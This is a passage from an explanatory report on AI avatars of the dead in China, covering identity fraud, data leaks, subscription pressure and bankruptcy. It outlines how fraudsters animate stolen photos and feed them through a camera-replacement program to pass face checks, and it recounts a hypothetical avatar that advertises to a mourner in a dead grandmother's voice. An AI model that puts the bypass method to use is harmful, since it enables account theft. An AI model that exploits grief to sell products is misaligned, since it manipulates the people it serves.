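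The platform reportedly insisted that the family complain before it would act. That is a poor policy, since the customers were victims too and a widow should not have to search for fake versions of herself. Platforms can do more. *当“AI李鬼”横行* (2026), on the technology site TMTPost, reports that Douyin's shopping arm used a new feature that protects people's likenesses to block 92,000 accounts in just over a month. That was nearly eight times as many as it had dealt with in the previous six months or more. The article's examples are living celebrities, such as the Olympic diver Quan Hongchan.

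### Identity checks and dead people's accounts

A face check on a phone compares the face with the account holder's photograph, then tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by flashing coloured light or prompting the user to nod. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told China National Radio that most attackers can get a photograph that passes the first test, and that AI video has become good at passing the second.

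In a case publicised by the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, two people collected photographs, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social app. They animated the faces and installed a program that fed the videos to a shopping app in place of the phone's camera. Once inside the accounts, they sold the owners' delivery addresses and details of what was in their shopping carts. The court found that they had violated many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest.

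Such forgeries are cheap. Litchi News's *8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑* (2026) reports that a court in Jiaozhou, part of Qingdao, sentenced eight people in a case where dating accounts registered with forged faces cost as little as 20 yuan. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes a Qingdao ring, perhaps the same group, that made more than 50,000 face videos. CCTV.com's *大学生用AI人脸伪造视频盗刷超5万元，被判刑* (2026) reports that a student bought access to a tool that turned a photograph into a video good enough for a bank's payment platform, and that his gang stole more than 50,000 yuan.

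The thefts can yield little money for the effort involved. A man in Nanjing bought data on 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per account. He received four and a half years in prison, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025).

None of these reports mentions a dead victim, and there seems to be no known Chinese case of someone using an avatar of a dead person to enter an account. The method would still work just as well with a dead person's photograph, and the victim could not notice or report a strange login. But a bank that knows of the death may freeze the account, and many services also send a code to the account holder's phone. The most likely culprit may therefore be a relative who has the phone and wants the savings without going through the inheritance procedure. Such a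 relative would not need an avatar company, because one photograph may be enough.

The April draft would forbid using a digital human to evade face recognition, voice recognition or other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*. For the dead, this ban has an advantage over the draft's consent rule because it applies no matter whose face it is or who consented. But it probably won't deter people who already risk prison, and better identity checks should help more. A bank employee told China National Radio that banks also examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth. Zhang Xiaohan recommends requiring a phone code as well as a face, but warned that services can't practically run the most complex checks on every request.

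### Leaks, resale and training

Huang Jinquan puts data security and privacy first among the ethical problems of AI resurrection. The concern is reasonable, but there seems to be no public report of a Chinese company that makes avatars of the dead leaking data or selling a family's files. The evidence again comes from cases involving living people's data. The Nanjing thief could buy records on nearly two million people, and one of the sellers in the Jiaozhou case offered identity photographs and everyday snapshots with names.

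An avatar company's archive would be more valuable to a thief than most of these records. Super Brain requires death certificates and proof of kinship, which help stop strangers from ordering an avatar but also mean that the company holds both a family's identity papers and its private stories.

Beijing's police have drafted a security standard for digital humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求* (2026), which covers leaks in more detail than the April draft. It would require companies to collect only the data the digital human needs, encrypt stored training data and limit access to it. These measures make sense for any avatar. Encryption, for example, would prevent a thief who copied a company's disks from reading the files without the key.

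Other requirements suit a digital shop presenter better than an avatar of a dead relative. The company's system would have to be able to remove or disguise names and identity numbers, and the company would have to anonymize records of conversations. But an avatar of a father has to use his daughter's name, and the record of last week's call is useful only if the company can connect it to her. The draft lists special requirements for government services, finance, teaching, social entertainment and medicine, but none for memorials. It also requires the "user" to consent to the collection of face and voice data. When the person copied is dead, the user is presumably the relative.

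The standard may not apply to the main sellers either, because it is a local standard for Beijing and both Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence are in Nanjing. They could adopt it voluntarily, and customers could ask whether they have.

Families would find it harder to detect a company reusing their recordings than a leak. Recordings of relatives talking naturally would help improve a speech model, and outsiders can't easily tell what a company used to train one. HereAfter promised never to sell customers' information. Robert LoCascio, the head of Eternos, told Grieshaber and Hadero that the rights to a voice copy belong to the person it imitates, who can pass them on to relatives, and that technology companies "can't get their hands on it". Eternos used language models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral AI, so customers had to trust it to handle the material it sent to those models properly.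 Nothing suggests that either company broke its word. The companion rules require consent for training, but this may not protect a dead father's recordings.

Data may also end up with cemeteries that offer avatars. Unless the cemetery restricts access, a stranger could presumably scan the code on a tombstone and talk to the replica. It is unclear whether the cemetery or the company keeps what visitors say, or who can delete it. The funeral trade does not seem to have a standard for such avatars, but it does usually record which relative is responsible for a grave. A similar record for each avatar would at least make clear who can close it.

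### Advertising and pressure to keep paying

In a 2024 paper, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge described how an avatar could exploit a mourner. In one invented case, a woman uses a free avatar of her dead grandmother, which starts recommending a food-delivery service in the grandmother's voice. In another, an old man secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to an avatar of himself, and after his death one of his children can't stop its messages.

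No Chinese company appears to have used a dead relative's avatar to advertise to the family in this way. The closest Chinese cases, like the video of the tea expert Zhang Tianfu, involve public figures and an audience of strangers. In a small counterexample from Botify, when Anthony told the character that perhaps he could slowly let his relative go, it replied that the idea made some sense.

Ordinary subscriptions can still put pressure on mourners. While HereAfter was operating, only customers on its unlimited plan could request audio files, so a family on a cheaper plan could lose access to a dead parent's stories if it stopped paying. In China, Yiyi pays an app only five yuan a month to keep her conversations with her AI mother. She might well pay fifty if the app's owner raised the price, because no competitor could offer her the same conversations.

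Du Cuilan, a deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, warned when the April draft came out that digital humans could "maliciously induce consumption". The companion rules' ban on emotional manipulation doesn't clearly cover a polite email announcing a higher price. The Beijing draft doesn't address prices. A right to take the data elsewhere would protect Yiyi better than a ban on manipulation, because the owner could then charge only what the service was worth to her.

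### What a bankrupt company owes the family

Under the Beijing draft, a company that shut down its avatar service would have to delete the training data, annotations and settings so that nobody could recover them. It would also have to record who deleted them and how, and check the result with specialist tools. If the company had run out of money, this would prevent its creditors from selling a dead person's voice. But the draft does not require the company to give the family anything first. If HereAfter had followed the draft literally, it could have erased every recording on the day it closed.

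The April draft doesn't fill this gap, because its deletion rule applies when someone withdraws consent, not when a company fails. The Personal Information Protection Law helps more. It allows near relatives to copy a dead person's data, and it requires a bankrupt company that transfers personal data to tell the people concerned who will receive it. A recipient that wants to use the data for a new purpose must ask for consent again. The duties to notify and to ask for consent work badly when the person concerned is dead, and the law does not clearly direct the company to the relatives instead.

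A daughter could therefore demand a copy of her father's data if she heard about the closure in time. The companion rules would require the company to announce the closure in advance where possible, but they don't set a notice period. Her right also might not cover the voice model and the written description of his character, which the company made itself, and even with those files she would need someone to run the avatar.

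If an avatar company goes bankrupt in China, customers who have paid for future service are ordinarily unsecured creditors, who rank behind taxes and employees' wages and often recover little. Owners can reclaim property that the company was only holding for them, such as a diary or hard drive that a family had lent, but a judge might not treat a digital copy of a recording the same way. Meanwhile, somebody has to pay for the servers and answer families' emails after most of the staff have left.

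Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass on customers' personal information generally can't sell that information in breach of the policy unless a court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. This makes resale harder, but it doesn't return a father's voice data to his family.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue that these services need a dignified way to end. A failing company should notify the relatives, give them several months to collect the material in ordinary file formats, and only then delete it. Regulators could require companies to cover the cost by putting a small part of each fee into a fund that other creditors can't claim. The fund could not keep the avatar running for long, because every conversation costs money and the language model may belong to another company.

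Until such a rule exists, families should keep their originals and ask for copies of everything else when the company delivers the avatar, because it will still have staff to handle the request and a reason to please the customer.
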